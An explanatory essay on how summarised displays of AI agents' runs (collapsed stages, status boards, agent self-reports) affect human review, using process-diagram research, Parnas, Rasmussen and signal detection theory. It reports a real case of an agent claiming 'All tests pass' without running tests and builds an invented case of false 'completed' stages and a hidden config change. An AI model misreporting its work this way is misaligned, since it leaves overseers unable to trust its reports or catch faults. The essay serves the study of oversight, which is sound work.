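# Do summarised views of AI agents' work make human review easier, and what do they hide?

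## What a reviewer sees of an AI agent's work

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task through a sequence of actions, such as reading files, running commands or browsing the web. A person states a goal, the agent works towards it for minutes or hours, and the person then decides whether to accept the result. The agent takes dozens or hundreds of steps, and few people read them all. Most see something shorter, such as a list of stages that open on a click, a board with one line per task, or a message in which the agent describes its own work. A *summarised view* is any display like these that collapses, selects or rewords the agent's steps instead of showing the full record.

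Summarised views can save reviewers from reading long, dull raw records, but reviewers may miss a fault in a step that nobody opens. Whether the benefit outweighs the risk depends on what the steps are, how the view hides them and what the reviewer has to decide.

### The parts of a run

A run usually opens with a plan. Some agents fill in a structured task list, others describe their next steps in prose as they work, and many do both. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined 5,851 recorded sessions of developers working with coding agents and found that the two kinds of plan overlap only weakly. Agents tend to write task lists early, in the terms of the user's request, and prose plans later, once they have read the code and can name the next few steps.

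The agent then acts. On a coding task, it reads files, edits them and runs commands, and it may also fetch something from the network. The software around the model records each action in the *action log*, along with the file or command involved. The agent does not write this log, so a reviewer can check the agent's own descriptions against it.

Agents also hand work to other agents. *Subagents in the SDK*, Anthropic's guide for developers building on its Claude models, describes how a main agent starts a sub-agent for a narrower job, such as a security review. The sub-agent may open dozens of files, but its tool calls and their results stay in its own conversation. Only its final message goes back to the main agent, which may summarise it again, so a user who reads only the main agent's answer may be reading a summary of a summary. Developers can still trace the sub-agent's steps because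 the software tags every message from within it.

The *self-report* comes last and is the agent's closing account of what it did. Some of its claims describe an action ("I edited the login page"), which a reader can look up in the log. Others are *outcome claims*, which describe a result, such as "all tests pass". To check one, the reader has to find the action that would have established the result. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the median run had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, so most of the work went unreported.

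The *trace* is whatever a reviewer can see of an agent's work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for the planned steps, descriptions of actions, summaries, citations and screenshots that a product shows its user. It studies Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser for the user and shows nearly all of these on one screen. A trace can therefore mix what the software recorded with what the agent wrote.

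Products differ a lot in how much of an agent's work they show. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Ten gave detailed action traces with visible reasoning. Six showed summarised reasoning without detailed records of tool use. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a rate limit. For many business products, it was unclear from the documentation whether a customer could follow an individual run. These counts are a year old and are based on documentation and demos, not tests of the products.

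### Collapsing, selecting and replacing

*Collapsing* hides a group of steps under a heading. The full record is kept, so a reviewer who doubts a heading can open it and read the steps. This is called drill-down. The reviewer has to choose which headings to open, often with little information beyond the headings themselves.

*Selecting* keeps some steps and drops others. Every item shown is genuine, but the choice of items can mislead. Magentic-UI takes screenshots at regular intervals, so it doesn't capture a page that appears and disappears between two of them. A list of edited files is also a selection. Even if it describes the edits fairly, it doesn't show that the agent failed to run a command it should have run.

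*Replacing* swaps the steps for newly written text. The writer may be the agent or a second model. Either way the text is a new account of the run, and it can be wrong even where the log is complete. A folded heading can hide the absence of a test, but a written summary can go further and assert that the test passed. (The border is not perfectly clean, because somebody or something has to word the headings.)

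Real products mix the three. Anthropic (2026) added a "focus view" to Claude Code, its coding agent, which shows only the user's last prompt, one line about the tools with a count of changed lines, and the agent's final response. Google (2025) launched Antigravity, a platform for running several coding agents at once, with the slogan "Verify with Artifacts, not logs". Its agents produce task lists, plans, screenshots and browser recordings, which the user checks instead of scrolling through raw tool calls. A screenshot is a selection from the run, while a walkthrough written by the agent is a replacement for it.

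The status board in Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view*, which Anthropic released as a research preview in May 2026, compresses the work even more. Each session gets one row, with a coloured icon and a line of text. Green means "Completed", which the documentation defines as a task that finished successfully. While a session is working, the software refreshes the line from the session's recent output, and at the end of each turn a small separate model writes a new one. Sub-agents don't get their own rows. If a sub-agent did the decisive work, its result can be reworded three times before it reaches the board: in its own final message, in the main agent's summary of that message, and in the small model's summary of the session. A reviewer can still open the session's full conversation with one keystroke.

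### Who reviews, and what they must decide

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, divides this work into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring means looking for cues that something is wrong, and intervention requires the means to stop, override or modify what the system is doing. A summarised view determines which cues a reviewer can find.

Reviewers need different information depending on what they are deciding. A user who asked an agent to compare ticket prices, and is deciding whether to rely on the answer, needs to know whether the figures are right and whether the agent assumed anything the user would not have. A developer deciding whether to merge a change into code that other people will build on needs to know about its side effects, including those in files not mentioned in the request.

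Safety staff at an AI laboratory instead decide whether the model's conduct is acceptable and whether the laboratory should restrict or retrain it. A correct result does not settle that, because an agent can reach it by forbidden means. A view that hides how the agent reached the result may make little difference to the user, but it removes most of what safety staff need to see.

The timing of review varies as well. Staufer and colleagues borrow a scale of user roles, from operator, who directs the work, through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. An approver decides on proposed actions one at a time. Three of the 30 agents in their index, all command-line tools, ask for confirmation before sensitive steps such as editing files or running commands. At the other end of the scale, six business platforms run agents that start on a trigger, such as an incoming email, and finish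 with no person involved. People can review those runs only afterwards, from whatever trace remains.

### Four meanings of "easier"

"Easier" review can mean that the reviewer spends less time, makes less effort, finds more of the errors, or has confidence that matches their accuracy. Time and effort differ because ten minutes with one display may be far more tiring than ten minutes with another.

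A display can make review faster without making it much more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had twelve people check finished runs with a standard trace display and with a redesigned one. With the redesign, participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy barely changed, and they were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. The sample was small and the estimates are imprecise. Still, a product team that measured only speed would have considered the redesign a success.

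### Sensitivity and criterion

There is a cheap way to find more errors, which is to reject everything. A reviewer who does so catches every bad run and is no use to anyone. *Signal detection theory*, a branch of mathematical psychology about telling a signal from noise, separates the skill of spotting faults from the mere readiness to report them, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it as a framework for people who oversee AI. It starts from the four things that can happen when a reviewer rules on a run:

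| | Reviewer rejects the run | Reviewer accepts the run |
|---|---|---|
| **Bad run** | Hit | Miss |
| **Good run** | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

*Sensitivity* is how well a reviewer tells good runs from bad. The *criterion* is how readily the reviewer calls a run bad. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, who apply the theory to AI models that review other models' work, describe sensitivity as how far apart flawed and sound work look to the overseer, and the criterion as the place where the overseer draws the line. Write H for the share of bad runs that the reviewer rejects, F for the share of good runs that the reviewer rejects, and z for the function that turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

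sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A reviewer who is quick to reject has a negative c, and one who is quick to accept has a positive c. Suppose two reviewers each look at 100 bad runs and 100 good ones. The first rejects 85 of the bad runs and 15 of the good, which gives a d′ of about 2.1 and a c of 0. The second rejects 50 of the bad runs and 2 of the good, which also gives a d′ of about 2.1, but a c of about 1. She can tell bad runs from good ones about as well as the first reviewer, but she accepts half of the bad runs because she wants more evidence before rejecting one.

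A summarised view could harm review by removing the evidence that separates good runs from bad, which lowers sensitivity, or by looking so orderly that reviewers become reluctant to object, which moves the criterion. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, showed that an interface can move the criterion without a significant change in accuracy or sensitivity. They had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some saw an AI recommendation, with or without further aids, some got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation, and some got no AI help. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but the people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they declared a theme present. Greater knowledge of the task improved sensitivity but did not prevent this shift. The direction of the effect may not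 carry over to agent review, because word puzzles are very different from agent runs and declaring a theme present is not the same as rejecting a piece of work. But accuracy scores can miss a shift in the criterion there too.

Nor is there one correct criterion. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard rule for people who check AI-assisted work statement by statement. Applied to whole runs, it tells the reviewer to reject once the evidence is likelier to come from a bad run than from a good one by at least this factor:

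β* = [P(good) / P(bad)] × [stakes on a good run / stakes on a bad run]

The stakes on a good run are the value of accepting it plus the harm of wrongly rejecting it, and the stakes on a bad run are the value of catching it plus the harm of missing it. If one run in twenty is bad and the stakes are equal, the factor is 19, and the reviewer should object only to very suspicious runs. If the stakes on a bad run are nineteen times higher, the factor falls to 1. In the model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), leaning towards accepting AI advice also improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person judging its advice. A view that makes reviewers more accepting is therefore harmful only in some settings, depending on how often the agent fails and how serious the failures are.

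### An invented example: the library upgrade

The following case is invented. A developer asks an agent to upgrade a software library, a package of ready-made code on which an application depends. The agent takes 60 actions, and the view groups them under three stages. When the developer comes back, the screen shows all three as completed:

- Install the new version (12 actions)
- Adapt the application's code (33 actions)
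- Test the upgrade (15 actions)

The headings don't show two faults. During installation, the agent got past a conflict by changing a setting in a configuration file. The code it rewrote in the adaptation stage relies on that file and assumes the old setting. In the testing stage, the agent searched the test files for outdated function names and read a few of the files, but never ran the tests. This is a bad run, and a developer who accepts it because it shows three completed stages has made a miss.

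Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a real case like the invented one, in which an agent reported "All tests pass" in a session where it had only read files and run text searches over the test code. How easily the developer in the invented case could discover that the tests were never run depends on how the view hides the steps. If it only collapses them, she can open the testing stage, but she has to notice that a test run is missing from its 15 entries. If it selects the changed files, the list includes the configuration file but gives no sign that the tests were not run. If it replaces the stage with a sentence such as "all tests pass", she reads a false statement and has less reason to look further.

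The configuration fault is harder to catch, even with every stage open. Changing a setting is a normal part of an installation, and the rewritten code is correct for the setting it assumes, so neither stage looks wrong by itself. The developer has to read the two together to find the fault, but a view that shows them separately gives her no reason to do so. Reading stages separately is enough only if they are independent, as the theory of information hiding assumes.

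## Theory: when hiding detail should help a reader

Before AI agents existed, researchers who study diagrams of work processes tested whether folding several steps into one box helps a reader. It helped in some studies, hurt in others and made no difference in the rest. In 2011 Stefan Zugal, a computer scientist at the University of Innsbruck, and his colleagues used cognitive psychology to explain these mixed results. *Expressiveness and Understandability Considerations of Hierarchy in Declarative Business Process Models* (Zugal, Soffer and colleagues, 2015), which first appeared in 2012, extended their explanation.

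### How folding lowers and raises mental effort

The explanation concerns *mental effort*, the mental resources a person needs to solve a problem, which here is answering a question about a diagram. Some questions inherently take more effort than others. For example, finding one activity is easier than checking whether a whole sequence of activities obeys the rules. Folding then increases or reduces that effort.

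A *sub-process* is a group of steps that the reader sees as one unit. *Information hiding* keeps the steps inside the unit out of view, which helps with *attention management*, or directing limited attention to the parts that bear on the question. Folding steps into sub-processes may also make patterns easier to recognise. A reader who sees a few well-named boxes may grasp what a process is for without reasoning it out, much as people recognise a familiar face. With a flat diagram, which has no sub-processes, the reader has to group the steps mentally first.

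The drawback of hiding detail in a box is *fragmentation*. A reader with a question about something inside the box has to switch between the box and the main diagram, which splits attention. The reader also has to combine the two and work out what a rule inside the box means for the whole process, which Zugal and colleagues call mental integration.

Their running example is a diagram of how to write a scientific paper. The diagram is *declarative*, meaning it lists activities and rules for them, such as "at least once", and otherwise leaves the order open. It comes in a flat version and a version with sub-processes such as "Submit paper" and "Revise paper".

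Suppose a reader wants to know whether the authors can get an acceptance after they finish writing. With the folded version, the reader needs only three boxes: "Complete writing paper", "Submit paper" and "Get acceptance". The steps inside "Submit paper" are irrelevant, and folding hides them. Information hiding applies to this question, so the folded version should make it easier to answer.

Now suppose the reader asks how often the authors must carry out the activity "Execute submission". That activity sits inside the "Submit paper" box, so the reader has to look in two places and combine two rules. The box is mandatory, and the activity is mandatory whenever the box runs, so the authors must execute a submission at least once. Fragmentation is the main effect for this question, so the flat version should be easier.

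Readers can also make mistakes when combining rules from different levels of a process. "Work on revision" is mandatory inside "Revise paper", but "Revise paper" is optional, so the process may involve no revision. A reader who looked only inside "Revise paper" would wrongly conclude that revision always happens.

Even when detail is folded sensibly, a reader may have to open several sections to answer one question. Zugal, Soffer and colleagues (2013), in *Investigating expressiveness and understandability of hierarchy in declarative business process models*, describe an analyst who wants to find every activity assigned to one role and will probably have to look through several sub-processes. Reviewers of agents often have similar questions, such as which files outside the project the agent changed or what it sent over the network, and the answers can come from any stage of a run.

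By the same reasoning, Zugal and colleagues expect folding to hurt readers of small diagrams, or at best to make no difference. A small diagram contains little that is useful to hide, so folding helps only slightly, while even one folded box makes the reader switch between parts of the diagram and integrate them. They don't specify what counts as small. The modelling guides they cite disagree even about the right size for a single sub-process, with recommendations ranging from five to seven elements up to fifty.

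### Isolation, and what "completed" means

Zugal and colleagues set two requirements for a sub-process. Its activities should serve a common intention, such as revising the paper, and people must be able to carry them out in isolation from everything else. *Isolation* means that a sub-process affects the rest only through what is visible from outside it. In these diagrams, the parent process, meaning the main diagram that contains the box, registers only the sub-process's state, such as started or completed.

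So no rule may link an activity in one box to an activity in another. If every activity in a box has the same rule linking it to something outside, one rule on the box replaces the individual rules. For example, the flat diagram has three rules that forbid authors to read reviews for a revision, write a response letter or work on the revision once they have an acceptance. The folded diagram replaces these with one rule that forbids "Revise paper" after "Get acceptance". A reader can therefore ignore the inside of a box without missing any connection between the box and the rest of the process.

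"Completed" also has a definite meaning. A declarative diagram can contain *completion rules*, which specify what must happen before anyone may close a process. The authors choose when to close "Revise paper", but they must first work on the revision at least once. Anyone who sees the box marked as completed can infer that they worked on it.

The reader of the higher-level view also can't infer how many times the authors worked on the revision, or whether they read the reviews. Zugal and colleagues remark that this may make no difference at that level, which is reasonable for someone who only needs to know whether the next step can begin. But a journal editor who wanted to know whether the authors had taken the criticism seriously would care a great deal about whether they read the reviews, and a person reviewing an agent's work is much closer to the editor's position.

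Zugal and colleagues define isolation only by the order of activities and leave out the exchange of data. Two boxes could therefore obey every rule about order and still interfere with each other through a shared document. This gap matters for agents because the stages of an agent's run share files all the time.

Software for agents offers similar black boxes. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, which sets out how one agent hands a task to another, lists "Opaque Execution" among its guiding principles, meaning that agents work together without sharing their thoughts, plans or tools. According to *A2A v1.0*, a developer guide by Ghumare (2026), the delegating agent receives a card describing the other agent, a task identifier, the states the task passes through, messages, and whatever the task produces. The specification defines a "completed" task as one that finished successfully.

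The short sample program that Ghumare reproduces has no comparable rule for when a task counts as "completed". The program calls the agent, posts whatever comes back as the result, and then posts the state "completed" with the text "Done!", without checking the result. The protocol does enforce rules about messages (a status update that arrives before its task exists causes an error), but those rules concern the form of the exchange. The program is a beginner's example, and a developer could add a check. Without one, "completed" means only that the agent stopped and returned something.

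Anthropic also uses the word "isolation" for sub-agents in its Claude software. "Context isolation" means that each sub-agent works in a separate conversation, so the main agent does not see the detail. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* recommends sub-agents for side tasks that would otherwise flood the main conversation with logs and search results. A sub-agent's effects are not isolated in the same way, because it can make changes as well as read files, as Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* explains. It may alter a file that later work depends on and return a short message that omits the change.

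Developers can reduce this risk. dak-dev's *Agents*, a third-party guide to the software, describes a setting that gives a sub-agent its own copy of the project. However, someone has to choose that setting, and copying the files doesn't prevent changes to an outside database or website.

### Parnas: hiding detail from people who change software

The term "information hiding" comes from software design. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, asked how programmers should divide a program into *modules*, parts that different people can write separately. His example was a small indexing program that reads lines of text, rotates each line to make versions starting with each of its words, sorts all the versions alphabetically and prints them.

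Parnas compared two ways of dividing a program into modules. The conventional division follows the order of processing, with one module each for reading, shifting, sorting and printing the lines. In the alternative, each module hides one design decision from the others, such as how the program stores the lines. If the programmers later change the storage method, they have to alter every module under the conventional division but only one under the alternative.

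Parnas expected such a program to be easier to read as well as easier to change, since people could study it one module at a time. Under the conventional division, a reader who wants to understand the printing module also has to know something about reading, shifting and sorting. Parnas called it his "subjective judgment" that the alternative avoided this, and he ran no test with readers.

Hiding detail mostly helped people who had to change the program. It can be wrong for a reviewer, who can't assume the work is correct the way a programmer using a module does. Parnas wanted each module to reveal as little as possible about its inner workings. He designed the sorting module so that its user could not detect when the sorting took place, which left later programmers free to change the timing. A reviewer who has to establish whether an agent ran the tests before it declared success needs to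 know when each step happened.

Parnas also concluded that it is "almost always incorrect" to use a flowchart as the starting point for dividing up a program. The usual headings in an agent's trace (install, adapt, test) are flowchart steps. The objection applies only partly here, because an agent's run is not a program that somebody will maintain, and a reader may well need to see its order in time. It still suggests the alternative of grouping an agent's actions by what they affect. In the library upgrade, one group would hold every action that changed the configuration file or relied on it, so the conflict between the new setting and the rewritten code would appear in one place.

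### Rasmussen: finding faults by moving between levels

Parnas's reader doesn't need to look inside the module. Jens Rasmussen, a safety researcher at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, studied people who do need to look inside a system, namely technicians who repaired electronic equipment and operators who ran industrial plants. From recordings of them thinking aloud, he derived the *abstraction hierarchy*, which describes one system at five levels, from its purpose down to its physical parts.

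*Up and down the abstraction hierarchy* (Lorin, 2022), a software engineer's blog post, applies the five levels to a system that releases new versions of software. The right-hand column below shows the levels for the invented library upgrade.

| Level | Lorin's release system | The library upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Move new versions through testing into use | The application works with the new library |
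| Abstract function | Check whether a version may advance | Replace outdated calls and confirm that the code behaves as before |
| Generalised function | A queue, a database, a workflow manager | An installer, an editor, a test runner |
| Physical function | The particular products that do these jobs | The particular commands and settings |
| Physical form | Source files, packages, groups of machines | The contents of the files |

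Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987), in *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems*, explain that people look one level up to find out why something is done and one level down to find out how. The reasons for proper function come from the system's purpose and pass down through the levels, while the causes of faults start with a physical change and pass up. In Lorin's everyday example, he answers in terms of functions when a colleague asks how to add a safety check to a release, but when an alarm goes off, he first asks whether somebody has just changed the code.

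An agent's stage headings are near the top of this scale, while both faults in the library upgrade are further down, in a changed setting and in a command that the agent never ran. The headings could still be useful. *A Model of Human Decision Making in Complex Systems* (Rasmussen and Lind, 1982) describes how an operator recognises a disturbance as a gap between the actual state and the target state, which can show at any level. For example, a plant manager can see that output has fallen without knowing which pump has failed. But the operator needs to know both states, and "Test the upgrade" gives only the target. If the tick beside it comes from the agent's own list and not from the result of a test command, the reviewer has the agent's claim that the target was met but no measurement of the actual state.

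Rasmussen stressed in 1983 that a higher level leaves out detail but also adds information about purpose, which explains how the parts below work together. Neither the log nor a summarised view that only shortens it provides this information. Rasmussen and Goodstein observed that plant operators got plenty of information about how equipment worked but little about why its designers had chosen it, although an operator who is thinking of overriding a safety interlock needs to know why it is there. The log of the library upgrade would likewise record the old and new settings, but not the reason for the old one.

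They also reported that the information people need to follow a set procedure is typically not enough to detect and recover from errors. A board of completed stages gives procedural information. It helps a user see how far the agent has got and when to step in with an answer.

The top level is still the right place to start for someone who must decide quickly whether to stop an agent. Rasmussen and Goodstein advise operators in an emergency to consider the overall consequences first, then whether they can rearrange the system to cope, and only then the root cause. Operators need the physical level to find and repair that cause. The theory therefore supports displays that let people move between levels. Lorin writes that he had yet to see one that did this well in software operations, where engineers at best get links from one system to another.

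*Making Sense of the Abstraction Hierarchy in the Power Plant Domain* uses examples from power plants to argue that the hierarchy has methodological and conceptual problems. *Making the abstraction hierarchy concrete* (1994) defends it with detailed examples in which the levels provide enough information to reason about faults that nobody foresaw. Many of an agent's faults are also unforeseen, since nobody lists in advance all the settings that an agent might change.

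### Four conditions for agents

A process diagram differs from an agent's trace in a basic respect. The diagram defines the process, so the rules inside a box are whatever the diagram contains. A trace is evidence about something that happened, and it can be incomplete or false. The readers whom Zugal and colleagues describe also have a definite question to answer, whereas a reviewer often has to think of the question first. For the benefit of folding to carry over to agents, four conditions have to hold:

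- **Isolation:** no stage affects another except through what the reviewer can see from outside.
- **Truthful status:** "completed" means that the stage did what its heading describes.
- **A question for the top level:** the reviewer can answer it without knowing what is inside the stages.
- **Enough size:** the run is long enough for the hidden detail to be a burden.

The library upgrade meets the size condition because it has 60 actions, and a single action can produce pages of output. Three headings give the reviewer much less to read. For a run of six or eight short actions, a flat list would probably be better.

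Isolation fails because the adaptation stage relied on a setting that the installation stage had changed. This dependency runs through data, which Zugal and colleagues left out, so the upgrade could satisfy their definition and still break. Opening both stages doesn't restore isolation, because the developer still has to integrate them mentally.

The testing stage's "completed" status is false because the agent never ran the tests. The software could have prevented this by refusing to mark the stage as completed until the log contained a test command that ran and reported no failures. This rule wouldn't show that the tests were any good, but "completed" would then give the developer some information. There is no obvious comparable rule for the installation stage, because the new version is installed, as the heading says, and the problem is a side effect that the heading doesn't cover.

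Whether the top level is enough depends on what the developer wants to know. If she wants to know whether the agent has reached the testing stage, the headings are enough and the hidden actions would only distract her. To decide whether to merge the change, she needs to know which settings changed and whether the tests ran, and both answers are inside the stages. The same view can therefore be good for following progress but poor for deciding whether to approve the work.

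### An illustration with invented numbers

The theory concerns effort, but reviewers also need to catch errors. A simple calculation shows how the two can come apart. Take a run that contains one error, and let *c* be the chance that the reviewer catches it from the summary alone. If the reviewer doesn't, *d* is the chance that they open the details anyway, and *f* is the chance that they find the error there. Then:

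chance of catching the error = c + (1 − c) × d × f

Suppose that c is 0.2, d is 0.1 and f is 0.7. The chance of catching the error with the summarised view is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.7, or 0.256. If a reviewer who reads a long flat log from end to end has a 0.4 chance of catching it, because attention flags, the log is still better per run.

The order reverses when the comparison is per hour. The table assumes that one run in ten contains an error and that the reviewer gets through 20 summarised runs or 3 full logs an hour. In the third row, the summary contains no clue to the error, so c is 0 and only the details can reveal it.

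| What the reviewer reads | Chance of catching an error | Errors caught per hour | Faulty runs accepted per 100 reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full log | 0.40 | 0.12 | 6.0 |
| Summary with some clues | 0.256 | 0.51 | 7.4 |
| Summary with no clue | 0.07 | 0.14 | 9.3 |

Which column matters depends on what happens to the runs that nobody reviews. If 20 runs an hour go into use whether or not they are reviewed, the reviewer with the summaries removes about four times as many errors as the one with the logs. If every run has to wait for approval, the last column matters, and the reviewer with the logs lets fewer faulty runs through. A user who depends on one particular run should care only about the chance for that run.

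The summary with no clue is the worrying case because the reviewer accepts 93 per cent of the faulty runs, yet still catches slightly more errors per hour than with the logs. A manager who counted only errors caught would see nothing wrong.

Opening the details more often would catch more errors but take more time per run. If the summary gave no clue to which runs contained errors, the reviewer would have to open the details of about 57 per cent of runs to match the full log's 0.4 chance of catching an error. If the average of three minutes per summarised run is made up of two minutes for the summary and, in one run out of ten, ten more for the details, a reviewer who opened the details every time would need twelve minutes per run and could review five an hour. The chance of catching an error would rise to 0.7, and the average number of errors caught per hour to 0.35. Both figures are better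 than those for the full log.

That result depends on *f*, which depends on how isolated the fault is. A chance of 0.7 is plausible when the fault lies within one stage and a reader can recognise it there. When the fault lies between two stages, as with the configuration file, reading each stage separately may reveal almost nothing. If *f* falls to 0.1, the reviewer who opens everything has only a 0.1 chance of catching an error and finds 0.05 errors an hour, both worse than with the flat log.

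Of the other conditions, truthful status and a question that suits the top level both raise *c*. Size affects the comparison with the log, because a reader of a short log would do better than 0.4 and finish in less than twenty minutes.

The formula leaves out false alarms, so a reviewer who rejected every run without reading it would score a perfect 1. It also counts all errors equally. If summaries expose mostly spelling mistakes and logs expose deleted data, finding 0.51 errors an hour with summaries may be less useful than finding 0.12 with logs. The formula doesn't account for reviewers getting tired during the day either.

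A reviewer has more chances to catch a fault that recurs. If the chance of catching it is 0.07 in each run, and the runs are independent, a reviewer who sees ten runs with the same fault will catch it at least once with a probability of about 0.52. That may be tolerable for safety staff who want to discover an agent's bad habits, but it does little for users whose runs came before the fault was caught. The chances may not be independent, because a reviewer who has opened a few stages and found nothing may stop opening them.

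The most serious simplification is to treat *d* as a fixed number, because the summary supplies most of people's reasons for opening details. *Diagrammatic Attention Management and the Effect of Conceptual Model Structure* suggests that readers of aggregate diagrams need something to direct their attention. An odd phrase or an unexpected file name can do that even when it isn't enough to reveal the error, and *d* then rises above 0.1 in exactly the runs where the details need checking. A false "all tests pass" lowers both *c* and *d*, because it removes the clue from the summary and the developer's reason to open the testing stage.

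## Experiments with process diagrams

Zugal and colleagues tested their explanation in July 2012 with nine people at the universities of Ulm and Innsbruck. All nine had modelled processes for at least two and a half years. They had studied training material on declarative diagrams, but rated their familiarity with the notation at 3.8 out of 7 on average.

The researchers chose four real processes, from software development, teaching, an electronics company and the purchase of an apartment. The two smaller processes had 8 and 11 activities, and the two larger ones had 23 each. The researchers drew each process twice, once flat and once with one to three sub-processes. Each participant saw every process once, two as flat diagrams and two with sub-processes.

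Participants answered eight questions about each diagram, for 288 answers in all. Half the questions were *hiding questions*, which a reader of the folded diagram could answer without looking inside any sub-process. The other half were *fragmentation questions*, which required the reader to look inside a sub-process and combine what was there with the rest of the diagram. After every answer, participants rated their mental effort on a seven-point scale. Some people rate everything as harder than others do, so the researchers converted the ratings to relative effort, where 1 is the participant's own average and 0.9 is ten per cent below it.

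| Type of question | Relative effort, flat | Relative effort, folded | Share correct, flat | Share correct, folded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | 1.05 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Fragmentation | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

Relative effort was lower with folding on the hiding questions and higher on the fragmentation questions, as the theory predicts. Both differences had a p-value of 0.043, meaning that differences at least this large would occur about 4% of the time if folding had no effect. But participants were slightly less accurate with the folded diagrams on both types of question, although chance could explain those differences (p = 0.30 and p = 0.12). A display that feels easier may therefore not improve accuracy, as was also the case when people checked finished agent runs.

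Accuracy had little room to improve, because participants got 273 of the 288 questions right. They made 11 errors with the folded diagrams and four with the flat ones. Zugal and colleagues traced four of the 11 to participants misunderstanding what a rule inside a sub-process meant for the whole process. Another four came from combining several rules, which also caused two of the errors with flat diagrams.

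The effort results are weaker evidence than the p-values suggest. For every version of every diagram, the average for the hiding questions and the average for the fragmentation questions add up to 2.00. This would happen if the researchers divided each rating by the participant's average for that diagram. Because the sum is fixed, a fall in one average forces an equal rise in the other, so the two significant results are one result. It shows that folding changed which questions were relatively hard, but not whether hiding helped, fragmentation hurt, or both, since either effect alone would move both averages.

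For the same reason, the scale can't show whether the folded diagrams were easier overall. Zugal and colleagues report that the difference disappears when they pool all the questions (p = 1.00), but the scale made that result almost certain. Their test also treats 36 averages from nine people as if they were independent.

Before answering the questions, participants described what each process was for, and the size of the diagram seemed to affect how much effort this took. For the two larger processes, the relative effort was 1.93 with the flat diagram and 1.55 with the folded one. For the two small processes, the order reversed, at 1.43 for flat and 1.72 for folded. Each average comes from only nine descriptions, and Zugal and colleagues report no significance test for them, but the pattern fits their prediction that small diagrams contain too little to be worth hiding.

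The folded version of the electronics company's process had sub-processes for supervising apprentices, handling incoming goods and dealing with complaints. Participants with the flat version identified the same three groups themselves, but on average first mentioned them 62 per cent of the way through their descriptions, compared with 17 per cent for those with the folded version. Nothing similar happened with the other three processes. Some participants also chose to hide information, either by putting aside sheets with irrelevant sub-processes or, with flat diagrams, by covering the parts they didn't need with a hand.

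### An optional step inside a finished stage

One especially difficult question concerned the software process. Its folded diagram had a sub-process called "Apply TDD", short for test-driven development, in which programmers write a test before they write the code that has to pass it. Another sub-process was called "Work with production software". Participants had to judge whether "Write code", an activity inside "Apply TDD", must happen before "Merge fix", an activity inside "Work with production software". Three facts settle the question:

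- "Apply TDD" must come before "Work with production software".
- Anyone who carries out "Apply TDD" must do "Write test" at least once, and "Run tests" directly after it.
- No rule makes "Write code" mandatory.

The statement is therefore false. A team could write a test, run it, close the stage without writing any code, and then merge a fix.

One participant found both activities, saw that they were in different sub-processes, and agreed with the statement because "apply TDD has to be performed before". That stage does have to come first, but this doesn't mean that every step inside it has been performed. Carelessness is unlikely, since the participant answered 29 of 32 questions correctly. The name of the sub-process may have contributed to the mistake, because anyone who knows test-driven development expects it to involve writing code.

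The developer in the library upgrade would make the same inference if she took the completed testing stage as evidence that the tests ran. The participant could have found the right answer by reading the diagram's rules more carefully, but the developer would have to check the log.

### Larger diagrams, conflicting results

Nine people and diagrams of at most 26 activities are a small basis for conclusions about long agent runs. Other researchers have used larger diagrams and more readers, and got conflicting results.

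Reijers, Mendling and Dijkman (2011), in *Human and automatic modularizations of process models to enhance their comprehension*, noted that designers used sub-processes widely without solid evidence that they helped readers. Reijers and Mendling had published a first account of the work in 2008. They gave 28 consultants two real processes, either flat or divided into sub-processes, and asked about the order of the steps. Dividing the process made no significant difference for one and improved understanding of the other. They suggested that the second process benefited because its diagram had more sub-processes. That is plausible, but comparing two processes can't single out the cause, because they differ in many ways.

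*On the usefulness of subprocesses in business process models* (2010), a report from the same line of research, concludes that dividing a complex diagram into sub-processes "may foster" understanding by hiding information. It also examines how software could choose the sub-processes automatically, and favours methods based on how the steps are connected. This fits the requirement of isolation, since readers have less to integrate when a sub-process has few connections to the outside.

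The largest of these experiments produced the least favourable result for folding. Turetken, Dikici and colleagues (2019), in *The Influence of Using Collapsed Sub-processes and Groups on the Understandability*, tested 60 employees of a large company and 140 graduate students. The diagrams showed two of the company's quality-management processes, with 46 and 47 activities and more than 120 elements each. Every participant saw both processes, in two of these three versions:

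- **Flat:** all the activities in one diagram.
- **Grouped:** the same flat diagram, with outlines around related activities.
- **Separate:** a main diagram with 14 or 15 closed boxes, whose contents the reader had to view elsewhere, on other sheets of paper or in a window that popped up under the mouse pointer.

Participants answered nine multiple-choice questions about each process. The average score was 5.59 with the flat version, 5.48 with the grouped version and 5.17 with the separate version, but these differences could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The number of correct answers per hour didn't differ significantly either. But participants rated the flat version significantly easier to understand than the separate one, at 21.05 against 19.10 on a scale from 4 to 28.

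A clearer difference appears when the questions are split by where the answer was. Three of the nine concerned only the main diagram, three concerned the inside of one sub-process, and three required both. Participants scored significantly lower on the sub-process questions with the separate version than with either of the others. The version made no significant difference on the other questions. Turetken and colleagues recommend flat diagrams, with or without outlines, and the sub-process scores support this more than the total scores do.

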